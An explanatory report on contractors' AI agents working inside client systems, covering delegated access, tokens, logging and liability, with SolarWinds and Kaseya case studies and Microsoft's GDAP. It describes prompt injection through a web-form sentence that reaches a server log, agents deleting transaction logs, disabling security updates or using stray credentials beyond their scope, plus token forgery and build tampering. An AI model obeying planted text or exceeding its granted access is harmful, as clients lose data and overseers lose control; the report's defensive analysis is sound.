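# Contractors' AI agents inside client systems: delegated access, liability and logging

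## Who is in the chain and what passes between them

Many organizations, such as hospitals, school districts and small manufacturers, pay an outside firm, or contractor, to maintain their computer systems. The contractor installs updates, watches for faults and helps staff who cannot log in, and the client gives it the access it needs. One common kind of contractor is called a "managed service provider". A single contractor may have access to hundreds of clients' systems at once, which makes it an attractive target. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and the Kaseya attack of 2021, the attackers reached many organizations through a trusted supplier.

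Contractors now hand part of this work to AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Given a fault report, an agent can run commands to find the cause and then fix it. *8 New AI Tools Aimed At Transforming An MSP’s Operations*, a round-up in the trade magazine CRN, describes products from Atera, Kaseya, SuperOps and others that sort support requests, reset passwords and install patches, increasingly without a technician.

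How widely contractors use these agents is less certain. ITSM.tools' *The MSP Agentic AI Execution Gap in Service Delivery* reports that seven in ten managed service providers said in polls from mid-to-late 2025 that they used such agents, but only 10% had mainly used them on the service desk or in security and compliance. SuperOps, which sells one of these products, commissioned the white paper behind those figures, and they may already be out of date. In a speech that Channel Dive reported, Kaseya's chief executive called adoption "too slow". Agents that sign in to a client's server by themselves are real products, but perhaps not yet the usual way to get a server fixed.

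### One ticket, from contract to command

In a hypothetical case, a contractor has 200 clients, including a hospital. At 02:10, monitoring software on the hospital's database server opens a ticket (a request for work in the contractor's queue) because the disk is 94% full. If the disk fills, the database will stop and the wards will lose access to patient records. By 02:14, while the on-call technician is asleep, the contractor's AI agent has signed in to the server and is deleting files.

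The chain that gave the agent access begins with a contract between the hospital and the contractor, agreed long before that night. It sets out which systems the contractor will maintain and for what fee, and it usually includes a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other. The contract need not mention AI. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide, separates two arrangements that are easy to confuse. In the first, a company hires an integrator to build agents inside the company's own environment, and often signs directly with the AI vendor (the supplier of the model or the agent product). In the second, the company outsources a function to a provider that uses agents in its own work, and gives up some control. The hospital has the second arrangement. It has no contract with the AI vendor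 and may not know the vendor's name.

Even with a signed contract, the contractor can't get into the hospital's servers until the hospital opens up its tenant, which is its separate area within a shared cloud service. An administrator at the hospital approves the contractor's maintenance program, and the cloud service creates a service principal, an account in the hospital's tenant that belongs to a program rather than a person. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its sign-in service, a program that serves many customers has a single master definition in its maker's tenant and a separate service principal in each customer's tenant, with the permissions that customer's administrator approved. The contractor's 200 customers therefore each have their own service principal, and the hospital can remove its own without affecting the other 199. But the contractor proves the program's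 identity with a secret or certificate attached to the master definition, and a thief who copies that secret can sign in to all 200 tenants.

The hospital's approval stays in force after a night's work is done. This gives the contractor standing access, which is access that stays usable even when there is no work to do, such as on nights when no disk is filling up.

Weeks earlier, the contractor's technician connected the agent to the service principal and wrote its instructions, which are to clear low-disk tickets without waking anyone and to call a human if that fails. When a ticket arrives, the contractor's software sends those instructions and the ticket's text to the AI vendor's model. The model replies with a command, which the software runs on the server. The software then sends the output back to the model, which replies with the next command, and this repeats until the job is finished.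 The vendor's computers therefore receive whatever the commands print, which at a hospital could include material that the hospital never meant to send to a third company. A fourth company may be involved, because the company that sells the agent may not host the model. Atera's agent, for example, runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, according to CRN.

More than one agent may handle the ticket. ConnectWise, which sells software to contractors, argues that a single agent handling a ticket from intake to resolution gives inconsistent results, because each step needs different context. In the hospital's case, a sorting agent labels the ticket "disk space" and passes it to a repair agent. The repair agent is a sub-agent, meaning that it takes its instructions from another agent. If the contractor has built the system well, it receives only the access that the repair needs. Some agents also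 create sub-agents on their own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies in 2026, warns that operators cannot always see the resulting delegation chains, which are the sequences of parties through which authority passes before one of them acts on it.

To get onto the server, the repair agent needs an access token, a usually short-lived digital pass that a program shows to a service to gain entry. The token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. Here the scope might cover reading and deleting files on the database server but not creating user accounts. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used standard for such tokens, explains that owners used to give outside programs their own password. A program could then do far more than its task required, and the owner could shut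 it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other program too. With a token, the agent identifies itself to an authorization server, which issues the token. The database server then checks the token and runs the command.

(A short lifetime protects less than it seems to when the access behind the token is standing. The pass may expire after an hour, but anyone with the program's secret can ask for another.)

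Whose name goes on the token is a separate choice. Impersonation means acting under another party's identity, so the system sees only that party. Delegation means acting for another party under one's own identity, so the system sees both. If the agent uses the technician's account, the hospital's server records the technician as working at 02:14, even though the technician is asleep. If the token names both the agent and the party it acts for, the server can record both. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues make the same distinction in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, where they write that a party impersonating another is "indistinguishable" from it within the rights that the token covers.

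South, Marro and colleagues argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the action in question. Under impersonation, the hospital's server can verify only the permission. Delegation lets it verify more, but it is still unclear who the "specific human user" is at 02:14, since the technician wrote the instruction, the contractor employs the technician, and the hospital wants the disk cleared. The scheme starts from one person and that person's agent, but a maintenance contract involves more people.

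### Three failures that leave the same log entry

While the agent works, the hospital's server adds a line to its log:

```
02:14:07  contractor-maintenance  DELETE  /db/archive/*.log  OK
```

The files were the database's archived transaction logs, which recorded each change and which the hospital would need to rebuild the database after a crash. They were large and old, and their names ended in ".log". At least three quite different sequences of events that night could have produced that line.

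In one of them, an outsider has stolen the contractor's access. Someone copied the program's secret from a configuration file, obtained a token and deleted the archive, perhaps to make a later ransom demand harder to refuse. The agent had no part in it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by staff of the US standards agency, explains that anyone who obtains a bearer token can present it, because the token doesn't prove who its rightful holder is. The post adds that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

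On another night, someone misleads the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. An agent clearing a disk reads a lot of text that other people wrote, including the ticket, the file names and the last lines of various logs. Without signing in to anything, an outsider could type a sentence into a form on the hospital's website, knowing that the form's contents end up in a log on that server. The sentence could tell any maintenance software to remove the archive. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts what text comes next and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so the problem may never have a complete fix.

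The misled agent is an example of a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) with permission to update the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file gave its name as the destination, and the compiler overwrote it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they cannot do the same for language models, and calls them "inherently confusable".

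On the third night, the agent searched for large, old files and the model treated the archive as clutter, with no attacker involved. NIST staff warn of this kind of damage, in which an agent with broad access takes an unexpected route to its goal and deletes a whole dataset. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a less dramatic example: an agent whose goal is to keep a system running turns off security updates because they require restarts.

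NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes much the same division. It separates three sources of risk: ordinary software flaws, such as weak authentication; attacks through the data that a model takes in; and harm done by models that nobody has compromised. It also lists models with deliberately planted backdoors. These fit best with the misled agent, since the agent is genuine but serves an outsider's purpose.

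The log line is the same in all three cases because the server records roughly what it checks, which is that the token is valid and that its scope covers deletion. The request does not include the reason for the deletion. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who works through a trusted purchasing agent and produces audit logs that "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

Delegation improves the log by recording the agent's name instead of that of a technician who was asleep at the time. But the log shows the agent's name whether a thief used its token, a planted instruction misled it, or it made a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires other records. An unfamiliar network address may expose the thief, and the text the agent read would contain any planted instruction. The contractor and the AI vendor are likely to hold much of this material, and the hospital little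 of it. Running the ticket again is a poor substitute because an agent may act differently on an identical prompt, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes.

The hospital and the contractor still have to act before they know the cause. If a thief has the secret, the contractor must replace it at once for all 200 clients. If someone planted instructions in a log, replacing the secret doesn't help, and the agent may follow them again the next time it reads the log. If the agent made a mistake, it may be repeating it at other clients while the technician is still reading the first complaint.

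### What an agent changes

Technicians, scripts and AI agents can all delete the wrong files. A fixed script can clear old files at 200 clients in the same minute, but it runs only the commands written into it. A technician can improvise, but only on one or two servers at a time, and the client can ask the next morning what the technician was thinking. An agent also improvises, at close to a script's speed and across as many clients.

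An agent's improvising makes its risk harder to judge beforehand. NIST describes agents as systems with tools for a range of "discretionary actions", and others at NIST add that an agent may try several paths to a goal, exploit a vulnerability, or pick up forgotten credentials that widen its access. The hospital could read a clean-up script and know what it would do. The nearest equivalent with an agent is to read the scope, which shows what the agent is allowed to do, but stray passwords on the server could give it access beyond that.

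The problem grows when agents act quickly at many clients at once. Suppose a faulty update fills the same disk at 60 clients on the same night. The contractor's software starts 60 copies of the agent, with the same model and the same instruction. If the model is prone to mistake transaction logs for clutter, more than one copy will probably make that error. The contractor could make a technician approve every deletion, but 60 servers would produce a lot of requests, and NIST staff warn of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. Standards are still being developed. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre on how to identify agents and control what they may do, is still open for comment, with no fixed closing date.

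An agent also has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract, owe the hospital a duty or pay damages. The same is true of a script, but a person wrote each of the script's commands, and that person's choices can be examined. Nobody decided that the agent should delete the hospital's archive. The technician wrote a general instruction, the vendor's model produced the command, and the hospital's administrator approved a scope that allowed it. Mayer Brown suggests that whoever had the right and the practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk. The firm concedes that this principle is often difficult to apply, because many causes of an agent's failure lie outside any one party's complete control.

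## SolarWinds and Kaseya, 2020 to 2021

Attackers used trusted maintenance software against its users before contractors had AI agents. In 2020, spies hid a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. In 2021, criminals took over copies of Kaseya VSA, a program that contractors use to manage their clients' computers, and used them to send out ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key. Government agencies, the two companies and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of both attacks. Their descriptions of how the attacks worked are consistent, but their figures for how many organizations were hit are less so, mostly because the figures measure different things.

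### A backdoor in a signed update

Orion monitors servers and network equipment for faults and can change their settings, so it needs accounts on much of the network. Administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges", according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Anyone who controlled the Orion server could therefore sign in to many other machines. The attackers reached their victims through a software supplier, not a contractor. SolarWinds also had a business, N-able, that sold tools to managed service providers, but SolarWinds reported in May 2021 that it had found no trace of the backdoor there.

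The intruders were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. More than two years later, SolarWinds still did not know how they had got in. Its best guesses were an unknown flaw in another company's product, a guessed password or a deceptive email. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the intruders tested whether they could slip changes into a release of Orion in October 2019 and began inserting the real backdoor in February 2020.

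They did this without touching the stored source code, the text that programmers write. They interfered on the build server, which turns that text into the program that customers install. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the tool they planted there. Once a second, the tool checked whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it checked that one source file was the version the intruders expected, because a mismatch could break the build and lead a developer to investigate. It then swapped that file for a version containing the backdoor and put the original back when the build finished, so anyone who read the source code later would not have seen the backdoor.

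SolarWinds then signed the finished file with its own certificate. A code signature lets a customer's computer check that a file came from the company it names and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The infected file met both conditions, so it passed.

Customers could download infected updates from late March to early June 2020. After installation, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then collected information about the system and contacted an internet domain that the intruders controlled, disguising its traffic as Orion's. The intruders used this information to choose which victims to pursue. In June they removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, six months before anyone found the backdoor.

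SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet address look-ups that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor in its Orion software, though press reports often said 18,000 organizations. In December 2020, the company told investors that roughly 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an infected version, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. It later explained that it had based the 18,000 on downloads. Some customers never installed what they had downloaded, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact anyone. SolarWinds did not give an exact number of installations.

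The government's count is slightly higher. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, spoke of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). The counts may differ because SolarWinds included only customers hacked through the backdoor, while CISA was also investigating what looked like the same group's work at organizations that did not use Orion. CISA found that some break-ins had started with a guessed password. On either count, fewer than one download in a hundred led to further intrusion.

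The purpose of the SolarWinds intrusion seems to have been spying. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued with three other US agencies, describes "an intelligence gathering effort". The US government later named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the intruder. GAO points out that the same access would have allowed much more destructive attacks.

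### From the Orion server to the cloud

The intruders mainly wanted email and documents, which many victims kept in Microsoft's cloud rather than on the local network that Orion managed. To reach that data, they attacked the link between the victim's sign-in system and Microsoft's.

In many organizations, staff sign in to a server on the premises. The server issues a signed Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) token stating who they are, and the cloud service accepts it because it trusts the signature. Weinert (2020), in *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs*, a Microsoft blog post, compares the server to a box office and the cloud service to a ticket taker who checks the hologram on each ticket. Someone who steals the means of making holograms can print tickets that the ticket taker has no reason to refuse.

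Weinert describes the path the intruders usually followed. They started from the Orion server, used its administrator access to reach the sign-in server, and copied the certificate and secret key used to sign the tokens. They could then forge a token for any employee, including the most powerful administrator, and make it last as long as they liked. The cloud service let them in as that administrator. A forged token could also falsely state that the person had passed a second check, such as entering a code from a phone.

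Next, the intruders used the administrator's rights to add a secret to an application that already had access to the victim's tenant, and signed in again as that application. The application's account was a service principal, like the one the hospital created for its contractor. A service principal can have several secrets at once, so the real application kept working with its old one. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) reports that the intruders usually picked applications that could already read mail, such as mail archiving programs. Weinert adds that the applications varied from victim to victim, and that some were written by the victim and others by outside vendors. CISA (2021) saw the same use of compromised applications and added credentials at public and private organizations.

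Each step looked like normal use of the cloud service. The forged tokens had genuine signatures, and CISA calls them "unauthorized but valid". Administrators are allowed to add secrets to applications. A mail archiving program normally reads a lot of mail, so the intruders' reading was, in Microsoft's words, "hidden amongst normal traffic". The intruders had impersonated first a person and then a program, and the second impersonation was hard to end. On 13 December 2020, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion, but neither disconnecting Orion nor changing the administrator's password removes a secret that an intruder has already added to a mail program.

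Some of the forged tokens had detectable flaws. Microsoft found tokens with an exceptionally long lifetime of exactly 40 hours, and tokens that arrived before their stated time of issue. An organization could also look for tokens that the cloud service had accepted but that its own sign-in server had no record of issuing. This comparison required both sets of records, and federal agencies varied in how much they had kept.

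Some victims were in a position much more like the hospital's. Weinert lists cases in which the intruders broke into an outside vendor and then used the vendor's account, which already had administrator access to the victim's systems. An intruder with such an account doesn't need a backdoor or a forged token.

FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, found the backdoor. Mandia (2021) described the search to Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. In late November 2020, an alert showed that someone had used an employee's account to register a second phone to receive sign-in codes. This is common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye's staff checked and learned that the employee had not registered one. More than 100 people worked on the investigation over the next weeks. After running out of other ideas about how the intruders had got in, they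 took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

Mandia said other victims "had no idea" of the break-in until law enforcement or a business partner told them. SolarWinds had earlier investigated reports from two customers that it later thought might be connected with the backdoor. It worked on one of them with the customer and two security firms but did not find the cause. The federal government also missed the break-in, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that this was one of the most worrying points for Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee.

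### Ransomware as a maintenance job

Kaseya VSA consists of a central server, which the contractor either runs itself or rents from Kaseya as a hosted service, and a small client program on each computer the contractor manages. Kaseya calls this program an "agent", but it contains no language model and makes no decisions. It carries out the jobs the server sends, such as installing an update or running a script, and needs broad privileges on the computer to do so.

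In early April 2021, Wietse Boonstra, a researcher at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), found several serious flaws in VSA. DIVD, a group of volunteers who look for security holes and report them privately, told Kaseya about seven flaws on 6 April. It had scanned the internet for VSA servers and found more than 2,000 contractors using them, each with many clients, and it feared that an attack could have millions of victims.

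DIVD told Kaseya but not the contractors. Breedijk (2021) explains the decision in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* with the example of a car that opens and starts when someone kicks the bumper in the right place. If the person who discovers this tells every owner, thieves will soon hear too, and even a vague warning about the bumper may be enough for them to work out the trick. Telling only the manufacturer gives it time to prepare a repair.

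Kaseya cooperated, and Breedijk praises its response as prompt. It had fixed four of the seven flaws by 8 May, but the one that mattered most, which exposed credentials, took longer. According to Oudshoorn's timeline in *Kaseya VSA Disclosure*, Kaseya fixed that flaw in its hosted service on 26 June, 81 days after DIVD's report. Contractors who ran their own servers were due to get the fix on 7 July, according to CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang*, but REvil, a criminal group, attacked on 2 July.

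The attack began at the download page for VSA's client program. Wiz's *CVE-2021-30116* explains that the page was open to anyone and exposed the client program's credentials, which an outsider could use to get past the server's sign-in check. Sterk (2022), in *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case*, blames a serious design flaw in how the client program proved its identity to the server. REvil combined this flaw with a second one, which DIVD had not reported, and could then upload files to a contractor's server and run commands on it. Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* reproduces the six requests that the attackers left in one server's web log.

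From there, the attackers created a job called "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix", according to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, whom ZDNET quoted, and the server sent it to the computers it managed as if it were an update. The job delivered a file named like a security certificate. A copy of a legitimate Windows utility decoded the file into a program, and the ransomware followed. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had altered VSA's code, and said the attackers had used "standard VSA product functionality" to spread the ransomware.

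Antivirus software on the clients' computers might have stopped some of this. But remote management tools do many of the same things as malicious software, so their makers often recommend antivirus exclusions, which are folders the antivirus program skips to avoid blocking the tool. Security researchers said at the time that Kaseya recommended such exclusions and that the ransomware arrived in one of the excluded folders. Kaseya's account does not mention exclusions, and it is unclear how many victims had set them up. They probably helped the attackers at some clients, but calling them a main cause would go too far.

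Kaseya counted fewer than 60 of its customers as direct victims, all of them running their own VSA servers, and fewer than 1,500 businesses downstream of them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Kaseya had more than 36,000 customers worldwide and that most of the 60 were managed service providers or similar firms. Sterk, writing for DIVD nine months later, gives more than 1,500 infected organizations. REvil claimed to have encrypted over a million systems, according to Wikipedia's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack*, but the group was demanding $70 million at the time and had reason to exaggerate. A total of around 1,500 businesses seems reasonable, or about 25 for each customer that REvil attacked directly.

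Those businesses had little in common except their contractors, and included medical offices, local governments and schools, some as far away as New Zealand. The supermarket chain Coop had to close 800 shops for almost a week, including some in villages with no other food shop. Coop rebuilt its systems from scratch instead of paying the ransom.

Kaseya learned of the attack the same day, when customers reported strange behaviour on their computers. It shut down its hosted service, although it had no evidence of a break-in there, and told contractors to switch off their own servers. For some, the message came too late. DIVD kept scanning the internet and gave Kaseya the names of customers whose servers were still running. *Kaseya Case Update 2* (Gevers, 2021) reports that the number of servers DIVD could reach fell from over 2,200 to fewer than 140 within 48 hours. Contractors who switched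 off their servers lost the tool they used to look after all their clients. Kaseya did not begin restoring service until 11 July, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*.

### Who stood between the attacker and the victim

| | SolarWinds Orion | Kaseya VSA |
|---|---|---|
| What victims trusted | A signed update from SolarWinds | A maintenance job from their contractor's server |
| Whose credential did the damage | SolarWinds' signing certificate, then the victim's own token-signing certificate and applications | The VSA client program's, which the server gave away |
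| Parties between attacker and victim | One: SolarWinds | Two: Kaseya, whose software had the flaw, and the contractor, whose server the attackers took over |
| Who could have stopped it | SolarWinds, during the build; customers, in part, by limiting what Orion could reach | Kaseya, by fixing the flaw sooner; contractors, by limiting who could reach their servers; clients, hardly at all |
| How it came to light | FireEye investigated its own break-in, more than eight months after the first infected update | Computers began to misbehave, and customers told Kaseya the same day |

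The SolarWinds intruders had to break into the supplier, whereas REvil used a flaw in Kaseya's product to attack the contractors' servers directly, without needing to enter Kaseya's own systems. The contractors' clients had chosen neither the product nor its security settings. Beaumont stressed that the attack encrypted the files of organizations that were not Kaseya's customers. Many of them may never have heard of Kaseya, just as the hospital may not know the name of the company behind its contractor's AI model. A client's only contract is with the contractor, which also matters when the client wants to recover its losses.

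SolarWinds' customers had more ways to protect themselves. An Orion server without internet access could not contact the intruders, even with the backdoor installed. Customers could also have kept the key that signs SAML tokens in a hardware module, a device that uses a key without letting anyone copy it. Weinert thinks such modules may have stopped the intruders from copying the key at some victims, and that the intruders then got around this by registering their own false sign-in server with the cloud service.

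Contractors using Kaseya's software had no warning of the flaw during the 87 days between DIVD's report and the attack. With a warning, some might have taken their servers off the open internet. But DIVD would have had to warn more than 2,000 firms, and a single leak could have started the attack in April, when at least six of the seven flaws were still open. Sterk notes that one of the flaws Kaseya had already closed would have let REvil work more efficiently. DIVD's silence therefore looks defensible, even though it failed to prevent the attack. The plan to give contractors with their own servers the fix 11 days after the hosted service got it is harder to defend. However, those contractors would have had to install the update themselves, and Kaseya may have wanted to test it first.

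The attacks came to light at different speeds more because of the attackers' motives than because of the defences. Ransomware criminals have to reveal the attack to demand payment, while spies try to stay undetected. A mistake by an AI agent could be obvious at once or go unnoticed for a long time. If the hospital's agent fills the disk instead of clearing it, the wards will know within minutes, but if it deletes the archived transaction logs, nobody may notice until the database crashes and someone tries to rebuild it.

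### How far the lessons apply to AI agents

SolarWinds' signature showed where the infected update came from, but customers also took it to mean that SolarWinds wanted them to run everything inside. Similarly, the hospital's log line identifies an account but does not show whether the contractor wanted the deletion.

SolarWinds could close part of that gap for software. In May 2021, it described a new process for building each program in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and comparing the results. The same source code should produce the same program each time, so an unexplained difference is a sign that someone has tampered with a build. Comparing runs is a less reliable check on an AI agent, because two runs may differ without either being wrong, or agree because they share the same model's mistakes.

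Investigators of the SolarWinds break-ins also looked for behaviour that would be odd for a person. CISA suggested checking for tokens used at the moment they were issued, since people take a few seconds, and for accounts that signed in from two distant places too close together in time. Connections from rented servers were another warning sign. An AI agent normally uses its token at once, and it may do so from a rented server in the middle of the night. A second copy may be using the same account from a data centre on another continent. Security staff who apply the old tests to agents will either get constant false alarms or turn the tests off.

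An agent's suspicious behaviour may be easier to spot than a technician's, though. CISA's example of such behaviour is a personnel department's account opening a database of security threats. A technician's work varies so much that almost anything could be part of it, but an agent that only clears full disks shouldn't need to read email. This advantage holds only if the contractor gives each kind of agent its own account and a narrow job. If one general-purpose agent handles every ticket under one account, its normal behaviour will be as hard to describe as the technician's.

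FireEye's discovery also depended on an employee who knew whether the second phone was theirs. No employee can confirm in the same way why an agent acted as it did. A technician can check whether a ticket existed and whether the agent's commands related to it. That check would expose a thief who used the agent's account without a ticket, but it would help less against prompt injection, where the ticket may be genuine and may even contain the planted instruction.

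A village shop in Sweden and a school in New Zealand, which had no dealings with each other, lost the use of their computers on the same weekend because their contractors had chosen the same software. An AI agent that works for 200 clients connects them in almost the same way. The AI vendor also connects its contractor customers, who may be competitors.

That higher connection could let an attack spread further than the one on Kaseya. REvil had to take over contractors' servers, and it reached fewer than 60 firms before Kaseya raised the alarm. Someone who tampered with the AI vendor's model or agent product could affect every contractor that used it, much as SolarWinds' update reached thousands of customers. The arrangement also makes an attack easier to stop. Kaseya could switch off its hosted service itself, but it relied on contractors to read its warning in time and switch off their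 own servers. An AI vendor that noticed an attack could cut off all its customers' agents at once. Every contractor would then have to do the agents' work by hand, possibly with fewer technicians than it had before using agents.

The SolarWinds intruders pursued only a tiny share of the organizations open to them. GAO describes the chosen victims as having high intelligence value, so the intruders may not have wanted the rest. But labour may also have limited them. Weinert notes that they adapted the attack to each victim's systems, which takes skilled people a lot of time. An AI agent can do this kind of work, because it can explore an unfamiliar server and decide what to run next. An intruder who took over a contractor's agent might be able to pursue all 200 clients with the effort that a few would have taken in 2020. Neither attack provides evidence for this, but the possibility is a reason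 not to treat the figure of about 100 victims as typical of what such access allows.

Kaseya could also repair its flaw, which a vendor may not be able to do with an agent's weaknesses. DIVD could describe the flaw exactly, Kaseya could write a patch, and DIVD had scripts to check which servers had installed it. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, private reporting will do less for agents. A researcher could report a sentence that misleads an agent, and the vendor could block it, but other sentences would probably still work. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat DIVD's scans. A VSA server had a public address that anyone could look for, but an agent that signs in to clients' tenants through a cloud service may have nothing comparable.

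Both attacks are also poor guides to how often contractors' tools cause harm of any kind. They are famous because they were so large, and thousands of contractors used remote management tools in the same years without appearing in any report. More importantly, neither attack involved software that chose its own actions. People planned the harm in both cases. Orion's backdoor carried out the intruders' commands, and VSA's client programs ran the job that the server sent them. The two cases are good evidence of what a thief can do with a contractor's access, but they can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent would delete the wrong files when nobody is attacking it.

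## Narrower access and legal duties for contractors, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, five months after FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor, Microsoft began to see the same intruders, whom it called NOBELIUM, attacking firms that resell its cloud services. Many of these resellers are contractors, because they also manage their clients' tenants. Microsoft's *NOBELIUM targeting delegated administrative privileges to facilitate broader attacks* (2021) reports that the group wanted the administrative rights that clients had given resellers. The intruders stole tokens, sent deceptive emails and tried common passwords on many accounts, but exploited no flaw in Microsoft's products. With the right account at a reseller, they could sign in to its clients' tenants as an administrator.

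*More Russian SVR Supply-Chain Attacks* (Schneier, 2021) quotes Microsoft as saying that it had told more than 140 resellers and service providers that the group had targeted them, and that it believed as many as 14 had been breached. DW's *Russian cyberattacks target more US networks* reports on the group's wider campaign. Between 1 July and 19 October, Microsoft told 609 customers that the group had attacked them a total of 22,868 times, though only a small proportion of the attempts succeeded. None of these figures covers the 14 firms' clients, so it is unclear how many organizations the intruders reached through those firms.

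In one intrusion, the group went through four providers to reach its target. In another, it used a feature of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that lets an administrator run commands on a server remotely. A contractor might use the same feature to clear a full disk.

From September 2020, Microsoft required contractors to pass a second sign-in check before using their access rights to clients' systems. In October 2021, it offered them two free years of a premium service with better access to sign-in logs. It also announced a report that would show contractors which rights they no longer used, and gave clients a filter for contractors' sign-ins. Microsoft found that contractors and clients often did not review these rights or remove them when the work ended, and it told clients to remove any contractor they did not recognise.

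### Named roles and an end date

These measures helped people find old access, but new access was still as broad as before. Under delegated administrative privileges (DAP), the scheme then in use, a contractor could act "indefinitely" as Global Administrator, the role that controls the whole tenant, according to Microsoft's *Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) API overview*. A contractor could also approve its own program for all its clients at once. Microsoft's *Migrate your CPV/CSP applications to use granular delegated admin privileges*, a guide for contractors, explains that the page listing a tenant's approved programs did not show programs approved this way.

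The replacement, granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP), limits a contractor to particular roles for a set number of days. Each role is a named set of rights. A Helpdesk Administrator, for example, can reset ordinary users' passwords, while a Global Reader can see everything but change nothing. The contractor requests the roles, and the request lapses after 90 days unless an administrator at the client approves it. Once it is approved, the contractor assigns the roles to groups of its own staff. The client can end the relationship early. In late 2023, Microsoft stopped giving contractors the old rights over new clients. For some contractors that had not yet switched, Microsoft set up a relationship with eight default roles and removed the old rights 30 days later.

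Microsoft's answers to contractors' questions say a relationship can be set for at most two years, but the contractor can turn on automatic extension without the client's consent. The relationship is then extended by six months each time it is about to expire, until someone turns the extension off or ends the relationship. Only relationships that include the Global Administrator role can't be extended automatically.

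The roles can also be broad. For most kinds of contractor, the default set for a new client includes Privileged Role Administrator, whose holder can assign other roles, including more powerful ones. Contractors can use just-in-time access, which gives a technician a powerful role only while a job requires it. But the contractor sets this up in its own tenant, so the client largely has to trust the contractor that it is in place.

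Suppose the hospital's database server runs on Azure. Under DAP, a technician who signed in to clear the disk could also have created accounts or changed the hospital's security settings. Under GDAP, the hospital could approve only Directory Reader, a role that can look up basic information about the tenant. But the technician might still be able to delete the archived transaction logs, so GDAP may hardly narrow the contractor's access for clearing a full disk. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)*, the group of contractor staff who manage Azure gets owner access to all of that client's Azure subscriptions, and an owner can do almost anything to the servers in them.

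Azure Lighthouse, a separate scheme, lets a client grant narrower rights over its servers. A client that wants to end access under both schemes has to close each one separately.

### Programs that the end date does not reach

GDAP gives roles to people, but the hospital's agent is a program. A contractor's program can have delegated permissions, which let it act for a signed-in technician and do only what that technician could do. Or it can have application permissions, which let it act alone, through its own service principal, with the rights that the client's administrator approved. The hospital approved application permissions for the contractor's program, so the agent could work while everyone was asleep.

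GDAP doesn't cover application permissions. Microsoft's guide describes consent to them as not "compatible with the time-limited minimum-rights contract" that GDAP manages. A contractor can't use a GDAP relationship to give a program a role, and a client's administrator can approve a program before any relationship exists. When a relationship ends, the contractor's staff groups lose their access. A program with application permissions should keep working because its access never came from those groups, though Microsoft doesn't state this explicitly.

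(Microsoft's documents are not entirely consistent about whether contractors can still get this kind of consent. The guide calls it unsupported for outside developers who use GDAP, while the answers to contractors explain how an administrator can give it by hand. Probably the contractor can't automate the consent, but a person can still open the approval page and click "accept".)

The agent could therefore delete files again the night after the hospital ended its GDAP relationship with the contractor. To keep the agent out, an administrator would also have to remove the program's service principal or revoke its permissions. If the program holds an Azure role that lets it run commands on the server, the administrator would need to check that role too, because ending a GDAP relationship does not remove Azure roles.

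A contractor that wants the end date to apply to its program can use delegated permissions instead. A technician signs in once with multifactor authentication, and the program stores a refresh token, which it can exchange for short-lived access tokens. If the program renews the refresh token at least every 90 days, nobody has to sign in again, so the agent can still work at night. The program loses access to the hospital when the hospital's relationship with the contractor ends. But one refresh token works for every client that has approved the program and has an active relationship, so a thief who copied the token and the program's secret could get into all of those clients' systems.

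### Roles and external identifiers in Amazon's cloud

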